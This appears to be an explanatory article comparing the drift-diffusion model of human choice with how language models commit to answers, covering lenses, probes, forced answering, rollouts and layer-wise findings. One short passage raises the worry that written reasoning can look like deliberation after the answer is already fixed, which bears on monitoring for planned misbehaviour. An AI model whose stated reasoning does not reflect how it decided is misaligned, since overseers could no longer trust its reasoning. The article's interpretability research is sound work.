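# Does the drift-diffusion model describe how a language model commits to an answer?

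## What is the drift-diffusion model, and what could it describe in a language model?

The drift-diffusion model describes mathematically how a person or an animal chooses between two answers, and how long the choice takes. In the model, noisy evidence for one answer over the other adds up until it reaches a set amount, and the decider then commits. Psychologists apply it to perception, memory and preference, and *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 academic works that name the model in their title or abstract. A newer question is whether it also describes how a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, comes to favour one answer over another.

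In the standard laboratory task, a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some of the dots move together, to the left or to the right, while the rest jump about at random, and the person reports the common direction. One instant isn't enough to judge the direction reliably, because the random dots may happen to jump the opposite way. Someone who keeps watching can average out this random movement.

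### The equation and its parts

Let x stand for the running balance of evidence, positive when it favours "right" and negative when it favours "left". This single quantity is the decision variable. The model has it change according to

dx = v dt + s dW

In a short interval dt, x changes by v dt plus a random amount s dW, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s² dt. The process stops when x first reaches one of two thresholds, +a or −a. The threshold it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there is the decision time.

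The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence moves toward one answer, so it reflects how good the evidence is. It is large when half the dots move together and close to zero when only one in twenty do. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, make the simplest assumption, that v is proportional to the share of dots moving together. The noise s sets the size of the random pushes. The threshold a is the amount of evidence the decider needs before answering, so it measures caution. The starting point is the value of x before any evidence arrives, which is zero for an unbiased decider and somewhat above zero for one who already expects "right". Non-decision time is the time the eyes and the hand need, and the measured response time is the sum of this and the decision time.

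Only ratios matter here. Doubling v, s and a together changes no prediction, so researchers fix one of the three, usually s. (Many papers put the thresholds at 0 and a. Their a is then the whole distance between the thresholds, twice the a used here.)

For an unbiased start, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give two short formulas:

probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

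mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

With v = 0.5 and s = 1, a threshold of a = 1.5 gives about 82% correct choices in 1.9 time units on average. Doubling the threshold to a = 3 raises accuracy to about 95%, but the average decision takes 5.4 units, almost three times as long. Halving the drift while keeping the threshold at 1.5, as if the dots had become harder to read, lowers accuracy to 68% and raises the mean time to 2.2 units. To get back to 82% on these harder dots, the decider would have to double the threshold, which would raise the mean time to 7.6 units, four times what the easier dots needed.

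All this assumes free response, where the decider chooses when to stop. In a fixed-deadline task, the decider must answer at a set time T, and in the simplest version it reports the sign of x at that time. It is then correct with probability Φ(v√T/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The difference between the two tasks matters a good deal for language models.

### Wald's test

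The same mathematics arose in wartime statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald and, independently, George Barnard studied how an inspector who receives observations one at a time can tell which of two known distributions they come from, using as few observations as possible. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the inspector divides each observation's probability under the first distribution by its probability under the second, and multiplies these ratios together as the observations arrive. The inspector stops when the product rises above an upper limit, and chooses the first distribution, or falls below a lower limit, and chooses the second.

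Taking logarithms turns the running product into a running sum, and the test becomes a random walk between two thresholds. As the observations get smaller and more frequent, the walk becomes the drift-diffusion process. For the dots, the correspondence is exact. If the drift is either +v or −v, a change dx in the decision variable shifts the log likelihood ratio by 2v dx/s². When x reaches a, the log odds in favour of that answer are therefore 2va/s², and converting those odds into a probability gives the accuracy formula above. The threshold in the first worked case is equivalent to stopping at odds of about 4.5 to 1.

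Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the threshold rule. With v = 0.5 and s = 1, a decider who always waits exactly 1.9 units is right about 75% of the time, while one who stops at a threshold and takes 1.9 units on average is right 82% of the time. With a fixed deadline, the decider would need about 3.3 units to reach 82%. The threshold rule does better because it stops early on trials where the evidence happens to favor one answer clearly, which leaves more time for trials where the evidence is less clear.

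The proof holds only if the observations are independent and the two distributions are known, so every trial must be equally hard. Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2011) point out that when difficulty varies, the same threshold gives different chances of being right. In the figures above, a threshold of 1.5 gives 82% accuracy on one set of dots and 68% on the other. The theorem also doesn't determine how high the threshold should be. Bogacz and colleagues derive the threshold that earns the most reward per unit of time. When Bogacz tested this on people, the 30 to 50% of participants who earned the most behaved as predicted, while the others set their thresholds too high.

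### What the model explains about people

Much of the model's standing in psychology comes from experiments in which one change to the task can be explained by a change in one parameter. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) had fifteen students judge the direction of moving dots at six levels of difficulty, with between 5% and 50% of the dots moving together. From the hardest level to the easiest, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and the mean response time fell from about 660 to about 550 milliseconds. To fit these results, the model needed a different drift rate for each level, but its other parameters stayed the same. In a second experiment, they told fourteen students to be quick in some blocks of trials and accurate in others. Asking for accuracy added between 120 and 200 milliseconds to the median response time and raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points.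 Changing only the thresholds was enough to fit these results, with the distance between them growing by about 40% when students were asked to be accurate. A third group knew before each block that one direction would be the right answer on three quarters of the trials, and the fitted starting point shifted toward that answer.

So the model describes both the tradeoff between speed and accuracy and the slower choices on harder items. It also links accuracy to response time. Under Palmer and colleagues' assumption, an item that people get right 75% of the time must have a mean response time 91% of the way from the fastest to the slowest the task can produce, whatever the parameter values.

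Response times cluster early, with a long tail to the right. The model produces this shape without extra assumptions, because no path can finish before time zero but some wander for a long time. The model also predicts that harder items will lengthen the tail and barely slow the fastest responses. Ratcliff and McKoon found this pattern. Across their difficulty levels, the 10th percentile of response times shifted by less than 40 milliseconds, while the 90th percentile shifted by as much as 300.

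The drift-diffusion model can match average speed and accuracy but still fail to match the shape of the response time distribution, which is a much harder test. Palmer and colleagues fitted the model closely to the accuracy and mean response times of two monkeys on the dots task. Ratcliff and McKoon report that Jochen Ditterich later examined the full distributions from the same experiment and found them nearly symmetric, which the standard model does not allow.

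### Slow errors and fast errors

With an unbiased start and one fixed drift rate, the basic model also predicts that wrong answers take exactly as long as right ones, which human data almost always contradict. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, derive the general result that the distribution of decision times does not depend on which answer wins. This is because the odds that x has reached the right threshold rather than the wrong one are the same whether it arrives early or late. In the first worked case, right answers therefore outnumber wrong ones by 4.5 to 1 among both quick and slow decisions. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* compares 10,000 simulated trials of the basic model with real behaviour and concludes that the model fits neither rats nor humans.

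People's errors tend to be slower than their correct answers when the items are hard and people are being careful, and faster when the items are easy and people are hurrying. The accepted way to make the drift-diffusion model fit both patterns is to let its parameters vary from one trial to the next.

Variation in drift rate across trials makes errors slower on average than correct answers. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with an equal mixture of two drift rates. Trials with the higher rate take 400 milliseconds and produce errors 5% of the time, while trials with the lower rate take 600 milliseconds and produce errors 20% of the time. Within each group, errors and correct answers are equally fast. But most errors come from the slower group, so overall, errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers about 490.

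Variation in the starting point has the opposite effect. Most errors come from trials where x starts near the wrong threshold, and they are fast because x has little distance to cover. Which of the two effects appears depends on how far apart the thresholds are, because a given shift in the starting point matters more when they are close together.

These additions have some experimental support. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, describe a study in which people told faces from cars while researchers recorded their brain activity. Sorting the trials by how face-like the recorded signal was gave two groups with clearly different fitted drift rates, so drift does seem to vary between trials of the same task. Researchers are still studying how much of that variation is really random, including Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026) in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability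 Replace Random Variability*. The additions also make error speed a weaker test of the extended model than of the basic one. Ratcliff and colleagues write that they have seen few, if any, patterns of error speed that the extended model cannot accommodate.

### Deciding before answering

In the model, the decider commits when x reaches a threshold, which can happen without any outward sign. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017) tried to measure when this happens in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*. Five people watched moving dots for a period the experimenters controlled, waited for a tone, and gave their answer. They then set a clock to the time when they felt they had decided. Kang and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to these reported times alone and used its parameters to predict how often each person would choose left or right. The predictions were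 successful for four of the five people. On trials where the estimated moment of decision fell about midway through the display, the motion before that moment influenced the choice more than the motion after it.

Brain recordings also provide evidence for the model. According to its entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when monkeys did the dots task, activity in neurons that control eye movements rose at a rate proportional to the share of dots moving together, and it reached the same level just before each decision, whatever the rate. A researcher would look for a similar pattern in a language model's internal activity.

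### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass.

In a forward pass, the text goes through a stack of layers in a fixed order, several dozen of them in a typical large model. The model holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, at each token position. Each layer computes an update to each vector from that vector and those at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this accumulating vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

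Suppose the text ends with a question whose answer is "left" or "right". The score gap, which is the difference between the scores of these two tokens, equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. If the gap is 1.5 in favour of "right", the model gives "right" a probability of about 82%, ignoring all other tokens.

That is the figure from the first worked case, and the arithmetic is identical, with the score gap in place of 2va/s². Echenique and colleagues note that the drift-diffusion model, without response times, reduces to the logit model, the formula economists routinely use for choice probabilities. A language model's probabilities for two answers follow the same formula by construction. They would agree with the drift-diffusion model even if nothing had accumulated inside the network, so any real test has to involve time.

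To write text, the system picks one token, adds it to the end and runs another forward pass on the longer text. It may pick the token with the highest score, or it may sample, drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before their final answer, and every token of that reasoning becomes part of the input to later passes.

### Two candidates for time

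Layers could play the role of time. The decision variable would then be something like the score gap after each layer, which researchers can estimate before the final scores exist. The residual stream suits this idea because it is a running sum. Other features fit less well. Each layer has its own learned weights, so there is no particular reason for successive contributions to resemble repeated samples of the same evidence. The pass contains essentially no randomness for a given text, so "noise" would have to mean differences between questions. An ordinary forward pass also uses every layer regardless of the question's difficulty, which resembles a fixed deadline more than a free response.

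A decision process can have a threshold even when a deadline sets the time of the answer. In experiments where people must answer on a signal, Ratcliff and colleagues treat the responses as a mixture of trials where x had reached a threshold before the signal and trials where it had not. They could not tell from their fits whether people answer the unfinished trials from partial evidence or guess. A network that settles on an answer at layer 20 of 40 and carries it forward unchanged would be like a trial where x reached the threshold before the signal.

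Generated tokens are the other candidate. Here the decision variable would be how strongly the model leans toward one answer at successive points in its written reasoning. Sampling adds real randomness at every step, and the model can end its reasoning at different points, so the length of the reasoning could serve as the response time. This looks much more like a free-response task. But the model writes the evidence itself, whereas the dots were external and their motion didn't depend on what the viewer thought.

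The psychologists who developed the model would also hesitate to apply it to pages of written reasoning. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to single-stage decisions with mean times under about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what it doesn't cover. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, thought that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts at deciding. A poor fit to written reasoning would therefore not count against the theory, and a good fit would extend it beyond the decisions it was meant to describe.

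Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have practical reasons to want the answer. One is diagnosis. In the drift-diffusion model a wrong choice can come from weak evidence, from a threshold set too low, or from a start too near the wrong side. If a language model had real counterparts to these quantities, its mistakes would call for different remedies: better information in the first case, more reasoning in the second, a less leading prompt in the third. (Whether a good fit would show that such counterparts exist is a separate dispute.)

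The other reason is to learn when a model commits to its answer. Developers and safety researchers read a model's written reasoning partly to learn why it gave that answer and to detect planned misbehavior. If the answer is fixed a third of the way through the reasoning, the remaining two thirds did not produce it, even if they read like deliberation.

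## What would count as a match, and how can it be measured?

To test the drift-diffusion model on a language model, researchers need to know which answer the language model favours before it gives one. Middle layers and half-finished reasoning don't directly provide this answer, so researchers have to infer it, and every method of doing so can distort the result.

### Reading a preference between layers

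The simplest method is the logit lens. A researcher takes the residual stream after a middle layer and applies the model's final output step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, write the reading at layer l as

p_l = softmax(W · LN(h_l))

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, LN rescales it to a standard size, W turns it into one raw score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities give the score gap at layer l. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, track this gap in 18 language models, for pairs of answers such as Springfield and Chicago for the capital of Illinois. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. An item on which the correct answer never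 leads gets the last layer's number, so the measure can't show whether errors are faster or slower than correct answers.

The residual stream is an exact sum of what the layers add, but the score gap is not, because of the rescaling. A layer that lengthens the vector without adding anything about the two answers will shrink the gap. A bigger problem is that the logit lens assumes the middle layers already store information in the format the last layer uses. An answer that seems to appear suddenly at layer 20 may have been there since layer 12 in another format. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the method's known faults: its readings favour some tokens over others, they are unreliable in early layers, and it fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

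The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. For each layer, researchers train a linear map plus a constant to predict the model's final output from the middle vector. The choice of lens can change the measured timing a good deal. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The relevant computation shows up only at layers 9 to 11 under the logit lens, but from layer 3 under the tuned lens.

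A lens that shows the answer earlier is not necessarily more accurate. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried both lenses on a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward and skipped the intermediate step, while the logit lens gave meaningless fragments until layer 58. They also found that the tuned lens's advantage in early layers came entirely from the constant, which is the same for every prompt. In a drift-diffusion analysis, that constant could be mistaken for a biased starting point. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) is more favourable to the tuned lens. It reports a check for bias from the training of the maps and concludes that the early readings do reflect information in those layers. It is probably safest to use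 both lenses, as Hu and colleagues did where they could, with similar results from each.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, here to predict the answer the model will eventually give. If one probe fails, that is weak evidence that the vectors lack the information. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that linear probes reading one token at a time did little better than chance on long reasoning texts, while probes that pooled all the tokens so far succeeded. A probe can also succeed by picking up information that the network never uses, a distinction Darade and Thorat (2026) draw in their title, *Represented Is Not Computed*. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes. When Gurnee and colleagues did this, the directions that best predicted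 the output were not the ones that affected it most.

### Reading a preference partway through the text

Forced answering interrupts the written reasoning and makes the model answer immediately, often by adding a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this after every sentence and treats the last change of answer as the point of commitment. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer changed and soon changed back about three times per text. The paper filters out these brief changes by counting a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. A noisy accumulator would also produce brief reversals whenever its balance was near zero, so this smoothing could remove some of the evidence for diffusion, though it may be reasonable for deciding when to stop a model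 early.

A model whose reasoning is cut off by the researcher may not behave as if it had stopped there on its own. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models cut off very early continue reasoning in the space meant for the answer, unless the researcher restricts them to a bare answer.

A rollout estimate avoids interrupting the model's reasoning. The researcher lets the model continue from the same point many times and counts how often it reaches each answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used 100 continuations per sentence. They object to forced answering because a model may need a step that it reliably writes late in its reasoning. Every answer forced before that step would then be wrong, even if an early plan had already made the right answer nearly certain.

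In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared the two methods on the same texts. They cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 500 maths problems after the first tenth. In 70% of the problems, at least six of eight continuations reached the right answer, but the forced answer was right in only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, all eight continuations gave the correct answer, −50, while the forced answer was 50, both at that point and four fifths of the way through the reasoning. Wang and Zhu conclude that models have the answer before they can output it.

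A drift-diffusion decider would show the same kind of gap even though it starts with no evidence. The decider in the earlier example is right 82% of the time. Before any evidence arrives, its balance is zero, so a forced answer would be right half the time. But if the process is run many times from that point, 82% of the runs end in the right answer, because the rollout estimate includes evidence that has yet to arrive. By coincidence, Qwen3-32B's ordinary accuracy on these problems was also 82%, so its average rollout estimate must have been about that high before it wrote a word. Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in the first tenth with random ones, and the estimate fell by only 2.8 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded, but we would also expect a small drop if most continuations were solving the problem afresh.

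Forced answering measures something closer to the decision variable, while a rollout estimate forecasts the final choice.

Rollout estimates also carry sampling error. With eight continuations and a true probability of one half, the estimate is off by 0.25 or more about 29% of the time, and with 100 continuations the standard error is still 0.05. The continuations have to be random samples, too. If the model always takes its most probable token, each continuation just repeats the original text, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*

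Zhang and colleagues use a finer measure. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether a sum was even and, at every token before the answer, compared the log probabilities of continuing with a "yes" verdict and a "no" verdict. They define commitment as the first point where the gap favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 0.88 when only the two verdicts are considered) and after which the other verdict never takes the lead. The measured gap depends on the exact wording of the verdicts, and requiring a larger gap makes commitment later.

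These definitions all identify commitment in hindsight, and almost any sequence of preferences that changes has a last change. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that in the median case the preferred action stopped changing with 50.6% of the reasoning still to come. A random walk between two answers, with no drift and no threshold, also last changes sides halfway through in the median case. So the time of the last change is not by itself evidence of a threshold. It also can't be measured more precisely than the spacing of the cuts.

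### Matching the parts

| Drift-diffusion model | Across layers | Across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Layer number | Tokens or sentences written |
| Decision variable | Score gap under a lens or probe | Score gap under forced answering |
| Evidence | What each layer adds about the prompt | The prompt and the model's own text |
| Noise | Differences between prompts | Random choice of tokens |
| Threshold | A gap after which later layers change nothing | A gap at which the model ends its reasoning |
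| Response time | None, since the depth is fixed | Length of the reasoning |

Noise is hard to match in the layers column. In the drift-diffusion model, s describes how much repeated trials of the same item vary, but repeated forward passes on one prompt don't vary. Passes on different prompts do, but partly because some prompts favour one answer more strongly than others, and that difference would be drift in the drift-diffusion model.

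The missing response time is less of an obstacle, because a process with a deadline can still have a threshold. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* uses the same equation, with two thresholds, for four monkeys. The experimenters set the viewing time for three of them, and the fourth answered when it was ready. Reaching a threshold determined when the fourth monkey responded, but for the other three it only meant that later motion didn't affect the choice.

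Researchers can turn written reasoning from a free-response task into a fixed-deadline one by cutting the text at a set length, so they can test one model under both conditions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) cuts the text at several lengths. But accuracy at a deadline depends on how the answer is extracted. A separate model, Jev, read roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the unfinished reasoning and was more accurate than the forced answer, by 8.4 percentage points when the text was cut at 500 tokens and by 3.2 points at 2,000.

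The evidence is the harder problem for the tokens column, because the model writes its own. An early mistake can therefore affect everything that follows, whereas a burst of misleading dots has no effect on the next burst.

### Five tests

In the drift-diffusion model, x moves by many small steps and, apart from the drift, no step predicts the next. Whether the movement is spread over many small steps can be checked with a measure from *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026). The measure is (ΣJ)² / (K ΣJ²), where J is the size of each change between successive rollout estimates and K is the number of changes. It equals 1 when all the changes are the same size and 1/K when all the movement happens in a single change. Independence needs a separate check, which sampling error can distort. An estimate that is too high by chance will tend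 to be followed by a lower one, which makes successive steps look negatively correlated even when the preference hasn't moved.

Across repeated runs of one item, the variance of x should grow in proportion to time, as s²t, until runs start reaching a threshold. If the runs come from items whose drift rates vary with variance η², the total variance is s²t + η²t². With s = 1 and η = 0.5, it rises from 1.25 at time 1 to 8 at time 4, a more than sixfold increase, compared with fourfold for a single drift rate. When layers stand in for time, all the variation is between prompts, so variance that grows faster than in proportion to time may only mean that some prompts are easier than others.

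One sign of a match is drift that rises with the strength of the evidence. Testing for it requires a measure of strength from outside the model. For the dots, that measure is the share moving together. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, two monkeys took less than half a second on average with the strongest motion and more than a second with weaker motion. Curth and colleagues vary the number of family relations, from two to ten, that a model must chain together to say how two people are related. Using the model's own final confidence would be circular, because over a fixed number of layers, a larger final gap implies a steeper average rise from the same starting point.

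*The stopping level should be the same for every item.* Hard items should take longer than easy ones but end at the same gap. The researcher has to identify the end independently of the gap, for instance by the token that closes the reasoning, because defining commitment as a gap of 2 guarantees that every item commits at about 2. Processing doesn't stop partway through the layers, so the nearest equivalent there is a gap that levels off at the same height on every prompt. The last few layers may complicate this, because they spread the probability out again in almost all the models Curth and colleagues examined. In one of them, Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on stories with ten relations reached up to 50% at middle layers and fell to 10% at the end, a drop they attribute partly to an unfamiliar prompt format.

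*No effect of new evidence after the threshold.* Of the five, this one most clearly requires an intervention. In the monkey experiments, researchers added 100-millisecond pulses of weak motion to about 12% of trials, and the pulses affected both choices and response times. In a reasoning text, a researcher could insert a hint at different points and compare its effects. Across layers, the closest method is patching. Curth and colleagues run two versions of a story that differ in one relation word, then copy a vector from one run into the other at one layer and one position. If copying the vector at the final position restores the original answer, the later layers take in nothing more from the changed word that would overturn that answer. Researchers should measure these effects on the score gap rather than the probability, because when the gap is already large, new evidence barely changes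 the probability, whether or not there is a threshold.

### Smooth averages and steep probabilities

An average can rise gradually even when every run changes in one jump. Suppose a model reasons through a problem ten times, in ten steps each time, and its preference jumps from 0 to 1 at step 1 in the first run, at step 2 in the second, and so on. The average rises by 0.1 at every step, though the preference is never between 0 and 1 in any run. Boppana and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose gradually as the reasoning went on. Their curve averages over many questions, so it would look much the same if the model had reached each answer in one jump.

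The variance across runs can separate the two cases. Among the ten jumping runs, it is 0.09 after step 1, peaks at 0.25 after step 5 and returns to zero at step 10, while the variance of a diffusing quantity keeps growing until runs reach a threshold. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty in their dispute over whether neurons ramp or step during a decision. *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* (Talluri and Nienborg, 2024) explains why it helps to record many neurons at once. With a language model, researchers can read every internal value in a single run, so they have little reason to rely on averages.

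The other trap is that plotting probabilities can make a gradual process look sudden. If the score gap rises one unit at a time from −6 to +6, the 13 probabilities are 0.002, 0.007, 0.018, 0.047, 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.88, 0.953, 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. Eight of them are below 0.05 or above 0.95, and nearly half of the total change happens in the two steps around zero. The steady rise therefore looks like a long flat stretch, a jump and another long flat stretch. The measure from Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, which would be 1 for equal steps, is 0.50 for these probabilities. Findings of all-or-nothing confidence in reasoning texts therefore need to be rechecked on the scale of the score gap.

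The conversion is easy with a lens or a forced answer because the scores are available. Rollouts measure large gaps poorly. If all eight continuations agree, the estimated gap is infinite, and even 100 continuations can hardly distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10.

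## Does the answer build up gradually from layer to layer?

A language model adds up its answer in a literal sense, because of how the network is wired. At every layer, an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time, each add a vector to the residual stream. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the rule reads

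h_l = h_{l−1} + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

The final vector h_L is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers added. To score two answers, the model divides h_L by its own typical size, σ_L, and multiplies the result by a fixed set of weights for each answer. Let u be the difference between those two sets of weights, and let Δ_l be everything that layer l added. Then

score gap = (u·h_0 + u·Δ_1 + u·Δ_2 + … + u·Δ_L) / σ_L

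The gap is a sum with one term per layer, divided by σ_L for the final normalisation. Some terms favour one answer and some favour the other.

The logit lens divides the sum so far by the vector's size at that layer, so it can distort how the lead changes between layers. Suppose the sum is 3 after layer 20, where the vector's size is 2, and 6 after layer 40, where the size is 6. The sum doubles, but the lead measured by the lens falls from 1.5 to 1.0.

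An untrained network with random weights satisfies the same equation, and so does a network in which one of 40 layers adds the whole gap and the other 39 add nothing to it, so the sum alone is not evidence for the drift-diffusion model. In the drift-diffusion equation, dx = v dt + s dW, neither the drift nor the noise depends on x. But each layer of a language model computes its addition from the running total it receives, so an early lead can change what later layers add.

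### Are the layers' contributions independent?

If one layer's contribution predicts the next one's, the layers are not behaving like fresh samples of evidence. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured something close to this in sixteen models with between 6 and 64 layers. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model and averaged every layer's vectors over the passage. Then they compared the layers in pairs. Their measure of similarity is 1 when passages that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other, and 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated. From these similarities they computed an effective depth,

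D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity of layers k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If the layers' states are all unrelated, D equals L. If they are all alike, D is 1.

A running total changes slowly even when the steps have nothing in common. The totals after 30 and 31 equal, unrelated steps have a similarity of 30/31. Gahtan and colleagues show that such a total over L layers has an effective depth of 2L/(L+1), just under 2 however many layers there are, so only a lower value suggests that the layers' updates are correlated. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this value, by 21 to 44%, and so did the sixteenth, Gemma-3-12b, once they normalised each token's vector. The shortfall remained when they allowed for the uneven sizes of the updates, but allowing for the similarity between updates reversed it. In the six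 models where they compared the updates directly, those from adjacent layers had an average similarity between 0.60 and 0.85, compared with about 0.09 for unrelated random vectors.

This result is only loosely linked to decisions, although it looks like a failed test. The measure ignores direction, so two layers could sort the passages identically while one adds to the score gap and the other subtracts from it. The passages were ordinary prose, with no pair of answers to choose between. When Gahtan and colleagues gave nine of the models random weights, those models also fell below 2L/(L+1), so at least some of the shortfall is unrelated to learning to decide.

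A true drift-diffusion process would also show correlated steps if its items differed in difficulty. Steps tend to be large and positive on easy items and close to zero on hard ones, so they correlate across items even when the noise within each item is independent. If drift rates have a standard deviation of η = 0.5 across items and the noise in a step of one time unit has a standard deviation of s = 1, any two such steps have a correlation of η²/(η² + s²) = 0.2. To separate the effect of varying drift from that of correlated noise, a researcher would have to repeat the same item many times, but a forward pass gives the same numbers on every repeat. The correlations therefore rule out independent steps with a single drift rate for all texts, but not the extended model, in which drift varies.

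### A jump at one layer

It is easier to check whether the movement consists of many small steps. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) put 2,256 factual questions to four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). A typical question was which country a person is a citizen of. The answers all came from a set of 62 countries, cities, languages and sports, so many questions shared an answer.

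Rana recorded the vector at the last position of the prompt after every layer. Averaging these vectors over the questions that received the same answer gives a central point, the answer centroid. Rana then took questions about people and places that had played no part in the averaging, and counted how often the vector lay nearest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% to 71% within a single layer. The other three models had a similar jump, and in all four it came between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. (The figures are from the paper's second version, dated 21 October 2026, which replaced one from June.)

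Averaging over questions can't have produced this jump, since averaging smooths out jumps that happen at different layers. At least 39% of the questions must have changed at the same layer. But being nearest is all-or-nothing, so even if a vector approaches its centroid steadily, that centroid will become the nearest one at some particular layer. As a rough model, each question can have a margin that is positive when its own centroid is the nearest. If the margins follow a normal distribution with constant spread, a rise from 32% to 71% means that the average margin moved by one standard deviation in one layer. Getting from 71% to 90%, roughly where most kinds of question stand nine tenths of the way through the layers, takes only another 0.7 standard deviations. By this estimate, that one layer moved the average margin further than the next several combined.

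The centroids seem to represent the answer rather than the type of question. A country's centroid, computed from questions about citizenship, also identified that country in questions about towns and films.

Rana also tested whether the models use these positions. For each wrongly answered question, Rana subtracted the given answer's centroid from the right answer's centroid and added the result to the vector at the last position, once, at one of seven depths. Late in the network, this made the model answer correctly in 83 to 97% of cases, compared with 2 to 4% for a random move of the same size. Before the jump, it almost never worked. Early moves might have failed only because they were too small, so Rana repeated the test on 224 wrong answers from Llama-3.2-1B, with every move set to a fixed share of the vectors' typical length. These moves still did almost nothing before the jump.

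The early pushes in Rana's experiment disappeared, which should not happen in an accumulator. If x simply adds up until a deadline, a push of 2 toward "right" at step 5 raises the final balance by 2, just as a push at step 25 does, provided x hasn't already reached a threshold. Later layers may overwrite the early pushes, or the vector at the last position may not yet hold the quantity that will decide the answer. The second explanation fits earlier research that Rana cites on how models recall facts. In that research, information about the subject of the question moves to the last position partway through the network, where attention extracts the answer, so the last position has little to add up before then.

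An edit at 90% of depth can still overturn the answer, but this doesn't contradict the drift-diffusion model. The model predicts that weak new evidence has no effect after the threshold, and Rana's edit was not weak, since it replaced one answer's position with another's.

The jump was much smaller for sports, the only answers in the set that are not names. Even at 90% of depth, the vector for a sports question was nearest to the centroid of the model's eventual answer 63% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 89% to 94% for the other kinds of answer. There were at most ten sports, all from one type of question, so Rana couldn't tell whether the smaller jump was due to the kind of word or the small number of answers.

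The vectors also kept gathering more tightly around their centroids for about ten layers after the jump. A diffusion process would do that too, because its average moves in proportion to time but its spread grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so different answers become steadily easier to tell apart. If anything accumulates across layers, it is more likely to do so in these layers than in those before the jump.

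The later layers don't seem to weigh alternatives much, though. Rana compared near misses, which are wrong answers where the model could still pick the right option in multiple choice, with questions the model couldn't answer in either format. At the jump, the rank of the right answer's centroid already separated the two groups about as well as the right answer's rank in the final output did. The right answer ranked higher in a randomly chosen near miss than in a randomly chosen gap in knowledge 75 to 82% of the time by centroid, and 77 to 82% of the time by output. The runner-up was already present at the jump, and the remaining layers added almost no information about it.

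### The same layer for easy and hard questions

Multiple-choice questions show a similar jump. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D after each layer in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the eventual answer improves most. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a set of common-sense questions was 26% just before that layer, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It was 87% just after that layer and 86% at the end of the network.

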